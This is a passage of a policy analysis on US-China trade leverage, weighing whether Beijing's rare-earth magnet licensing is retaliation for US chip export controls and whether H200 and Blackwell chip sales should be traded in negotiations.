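The timing only partly supports Triolo. The April licences came two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, which were the more likely trigger. The October expansion fits his account better, because it followed within two weeks of the Affiliates Rule, which extended American blacklists to companies' subsidiaries. Washington later suspended that rule, so Beijing has some reason to think retaliation works, at least against a control that affects thousands of companies at once.

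Narrower controls might provoke less retaliation, but Beijing objects to narrow ones too. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing called the three chip measures a threat to global supply chains when they entered the defence bill in July 2026.

If the controls achieve little, Washington should be happy to exchange them for a secure supply of magnets, but China could withdraw its side of the deal more easily. Beijing can stop issuing rare-earth licences whenever it likes, while H200s already delivered to China would keep working for years. A negotiator who still wanted to trade computing power would do better to offer something equally easy to withdraw, such as rented chips, or H200s in small instalments that depend on continued shipments of magnets.

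Treating the controls as negotiable also gives China a reason to look for new ways to pressure the US. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that when Trump met Xi in September 2026, Senate Democrats pressed Trump over how he would deal with Xi. The defence bill would take Blackwell sales out of such talks for 18 months, so China could not pressure Trump into allowing them, but he also could not offer them in return for anything.
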